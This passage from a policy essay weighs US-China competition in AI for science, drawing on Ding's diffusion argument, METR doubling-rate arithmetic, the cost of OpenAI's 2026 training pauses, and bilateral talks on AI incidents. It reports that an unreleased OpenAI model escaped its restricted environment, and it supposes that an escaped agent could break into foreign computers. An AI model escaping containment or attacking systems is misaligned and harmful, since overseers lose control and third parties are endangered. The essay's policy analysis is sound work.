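The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that such comparisons measure the right thing. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), he argued that people overestimate China because they look at its ability to produce innovations and neglect its weaker record of spreading them through the economy. The United States also has an advantage in computing, as Bajraktari notes. China's DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much worse than OpenAI's Astra on the physics problems of Chandra and colleagues, though one model's result on one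 test is weak evidence about a country. Gil has good reason to call China a serious competitor in science, but its position in AI for science is harder to establish.

### Whether a lead would last

Bajraktari argues that countries which adopt new scientific instruments fastest "set the terms for everyone else", and gives the telescope as an example. It is an odd choice because the telescope spread so quickly. When Hans Lipperhey applied for a Dutch patent on it in 1608, the authorities refused, partly because other people already knew how to make one. Within a year Galileo was using telescopes in Italy and Thomas Harriot was using one in England.

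The Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the Genesis Mission, did not produce a long monopoly either. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. AlphaFold's predictions spread even faster because Google DeepMind put them online for anyone to use, including scientists in China. Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that technologies with many uses have favoured the countries that adopted them most widely, which were not always the ones that invented them. On this view, the "diffusion barrier" Gil described at home is a bigger problem than a Chinese laboratory getting a result first.

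A lead could last if it reinforced itself, for instance if better AI sped up AI development more for the leader than for the follower. If both countries' agents double the length of task they can complete every 129 days, the rate METR found, a country six months ahead has agents that can handle tasks 2.7 times as long. It will still be six months ahead in 2030 unless it progresses faster than the other country. A lead can also last when the knowledge is secret or depends on factory experience, as in making advanced chips. This applies more to some of Gil's challenges, such as nuclear weapons and semiconductors, than to basic science.

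### What caution costs

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give a rough idea of how much ground a company loses by being cautious. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI stopped some training again for 11 days in September. At METR's rate of progress, a rival that kept working through those 25 days would have increased the length of task its agents could complete by about 14%. That is an upper estimate of the rival's gain on OpenAI if OpenAI's other research continued. The 25 days are less than 1% of the ten years Gil has to double research productivity.

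DOE took longer than that to choose its small research teams. If speed is decisive, faster grant decisions would save more time than weaker precautions would. Carelessness also causes delays. OpenAI would not have needed the September pause if its containment had held.

If one country paused for a year, however, a rival's progress at the same rate would amount to almost three doublings, enough for its agents to handle tasks about seven times as long. People who favour a slowdown therefore usually want several developers to join it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Agreement might be hard to reach, though. China's government dismissed calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Chinese Government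 Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown*.

The two governments have nevertheless started talking about the risks. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

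Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

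These talks are a long way from a joint slowdown. A working incident channel would be useful even if neither country slowed down. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory could break into a Chinese computer, and Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.
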